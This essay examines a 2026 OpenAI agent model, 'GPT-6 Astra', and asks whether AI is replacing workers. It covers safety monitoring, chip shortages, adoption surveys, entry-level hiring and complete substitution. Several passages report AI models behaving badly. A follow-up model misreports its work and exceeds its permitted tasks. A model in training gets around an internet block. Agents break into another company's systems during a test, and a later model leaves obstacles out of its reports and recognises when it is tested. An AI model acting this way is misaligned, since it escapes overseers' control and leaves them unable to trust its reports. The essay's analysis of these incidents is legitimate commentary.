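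A security incident had already slowed development. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It also delayed the largest training run for a future version until August 28.

Software monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warns that this safeguard can also interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may then have to approve the next step, while a task running through a developer's own software stops. If false alarms occurred on average once every 100 hours of running time, about a third of 40-hour tasks would stop at least once, so an employer who wanted an agent to work unattended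 would need someone on call.

### Too few chips for the demand

Monitoring also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors all customer work in which Astra uses tools, "with significant compute cost".

By September 9, OpenAI was describing demand as "unprecedented". Two days later, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, even though its computing capacity had grown 9.5-fold since 2023. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Business Today's *OpenAI pauses $200 Pro subscriptions* notes that people could still buy cheaper plans or pay by the token.

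Prices may explain why OpenAI chose that plan. GPT-6 Astra cost developers $50 per million output tokens, so $200 would buy 4 million. Epoch AI estimates that a working day of METR's software tasks takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens. A subscriber who kept an agent busy could therefore use $200 worth of output in half a day to five days of a month-long plan. Subscribers may use less, and OpenAI's own costs are lower than its prices. Still, a flat fee gives heavy users little reason to save tokens when chips are scarce.

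### The shelved GPT-6.1 and its replacement

On September 28, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

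Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that developers want a model that keeps trying when a task becomes difficult, but that a more persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Persistence helps make a model useful for long projects, so this safety problem affects how much labour the model could replace.

In a separate incident on September 20, a research model that OpenAI was still training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better precautions.

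Safety tests can also give conflicting results about the same model. OpenAI set traps based on the Hugging Face break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a target's software suppliers without permission. OpenAI had put particular effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions, so a test modelled on a known incident may make Astra look safer than it is in other situations.

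OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in a test with recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It is the first model OpenAI has sold with a "High" rating for its ability to help improve AI systems.

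In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often leaves known obstacles out of its reports. An employer who relies on those reports could miss work that needs fixing. The model also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

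Reports differ on how much of GPT-6.2's hacking ability customers can use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that OpenAI now sells to the public roughly the same capability it had limited to approved security teams two weeks earlier. But Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 has stricter default limits, which make it less helpful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The disagreement is mostly about whether to count what the model can do or what it will do for an ordinary customer. The limits also matter less if users can get around them. In early tests, GPT-6.2 was easier to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI tightened its refusals.

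| What OpenAI had | Who could use it | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions, September | A small group of testers | Risk of misuse |
| GPT-6 Astra through the $200 Pro plan, from about September 11 | Existing subscribers only | Too little computing capacity |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | Going beyond its task and misreporting its work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals, November | A smaller group with separate approval | Risk of misuse |

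Any of these reasons can keep a working model from customers, but most of the delays were short. Paying users got GPT-6 Astra within days of its launch, and seven weeks passed between the news about GPT-6.1 and the release of GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Restrictions like these can explain why a firm waits a few weeks or can't use a particular function, but not why an economy takes years to change.

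### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau found that about 18% of US businesses used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Both times, it asked whether the business had used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. Four percentage points in eight months is steady growth, but the question measures how many businesses use AI, not how much they use it. A bakery that asked a chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as an insurer that handles most of its claims with agents.

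The share of firms that use AI can be much larger than the share of labour it replaces. Suppose that 22% of equally sized firms use AI, a fifth of the workers in those firms use it, and it does a tenth of those workers' tasks. AI then does 0.44% of all the work.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as before. The 37% covers firms of all sizes, so it doesn't show how many large firms with agents are profiting from them. Respondents also estimate the effect themselves, and it could be tiny. The comparison over time is more useful, because agents spread quickly among large firms while the share of companies reporting a financial effect stayed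 flat.

Both numbers depend heavily on how a firm sets up its agents. OpenAI lets companies limit Astra to approved websites and programs and require a person's approval before important actions, so they can start small and expand. A firm counts as having adopted Astra whether it lets the model read one database and draft emails or issue refunds overnight. OpenAI found that in simulated office work, Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which should persuade some firms to loosen these controls. They would still want to know the remaining error rate, because an 89% reduction from a high rate can leave too many errors.

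### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing workers, inexperienced people in computer-based jobs would likely be among the first affected. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in August 2026 that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

The 19% gap is measured against a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in exposed jobs stays at 100 while employment in the comparison group rises from 100 to 123, the gap is 19% even if nobody has been laid off. Firms can also produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, which is easier than dismissing staff but still bad for people trying to start a career.

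Remote work offers another explanation. Many jobs that AI can help with consist of computer work, much of which people can do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Young people in exposed jobs would then fall behind even if AI had no effect. The best way to separate the two explanations is to compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much AI can help. If the gap persists between those jobs, remote work can't fully explain it.

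Wu looked at unemployment among graduates and found no spike. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in demand for graduates, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford result. Suppose exposed jobs employ 20 of every 100 young graduates, and a 19% shortfall removes about four of those jobs. If three of the four people take other work, unemployment rises by only one percentage point. Anyone who goes back to university and stops looking for work doesn't count as unemployed. The three who found other jobs may earn less than they had expected, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

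The employment evidence therefore supports concern about entry-level hiring in some occupations, with AI as one plausible cause. It does not measure Astra's effects, because the Stanford update and the Census and McKinsey figures were all published or collected before the September launch.

### What a complete substitute would change

Many economists expect AI to change the economy slowly. Most jobs include some tasks that AI does badly, and these become bottlenecks when the rest speeds up. Someone also has to take legal responsibility for mistakes, and firms need time to reorganise. Carl Shulman, who has researched the economics of advanced AI, is a prominent defender of the opposite view. He expects these limits to disappear if AI can do everything a worker does at a much lower price.

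Both sides can accept Amdahl's law, under which the work left to humans limits the speedup. If AI instantly does 99% of a job, the job gets done 100 times faster, and at 100% there is no human work left to wait for. They disagree largely about whether AI will soon do the last few percent, and whether experience with incomplete systems helps predict what happens when it does.

Completeness matters because a firm has to reorganise jobs to save on wages when AI does only part of the work. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work of each of five employees. To cut its wage bill, the firm must combine the remaining work into one job, which requires one person with all the necessary skills. Otherwise, it keeps paying five salaries plus the cost of the AI. A complete substitute can take over one job as it stands, with the same inputs and deadlines, so the firm can start saving without redesigning the other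 four.

A low price also helps with liability, because the savings can pay for insurance. At the earlier estimate of $14 an hour, an AI that replaced a $50-an-hour employee would save $72,000 over a 2,000-hour year. If insurance against its mistakes cost $10,000 a year and reorganising cost $50,000, the firm would recover the $50,000 in about ten months. Firms that adopted AI early could undercut those that waited, and new companies could avoid reorganising by starting with AI.

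Low prices can't remove every obstacle to deployment. A law requiring a licensed doctor to sign prescriptions applies until legislators change it, however good the software is. Some customers will still pay for a human teacher or therapist. Physical work needs robots as well as a capable model. A rush to employ copies of the model would run into the chip shortage that OpenAI faced in September and push prices up.

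Firms would also need evidence that a substitute was complete. To be 95% confident that a system makes a catastrophic mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without such a mistake. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes of review per task, checking them would take around 5,450 hours, or almost three years for one reviewer. A large company could do this within weeks with more reviewers, and others could rely on its results. This is a reason to expect a delay of months, perhaps longer in fields such as medicine where rarer mistakes matter, but not decades.

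Data from 2026 mainly concern incomplete systems, and for those systems they support the economists who expect slow change. Agents spread among large firms, but the number of companies reporting an effect on earnings did not rise. Developers using AI wrote much more code but released only somewhat more software. The rush for Astra supports faster change in one respect, because it shows that customers can adopt a new model within days when signing up is easy, although buying a subscription is much simpler than handing a job over to AI.

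This evidence doesn't test Shulman's prediction, because none of the systems in these data could do most jobs in full without supervision. Firms' slow adoption of tools that need checking doesn't show that they would be slow to adopt AI that doesn't. High benchmark scores don't support his prediction either, unless there is also evidence that the AI can do everything the job involves.

A real test would start with one occupation in which AI can do the whole job, including handling exceptions and checking the work, for less than a worker's wage. Researchers could then measure how long employers took to switch and which obstacles remained. AI companies are a good place to look first because they get new models before anyone else and know how to use them. If OpenAI had a complete substitute for its own researchers, it would have little reason to keep hiring them. In September, however, its plans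 still relied on people to direct the research and set its priorities.
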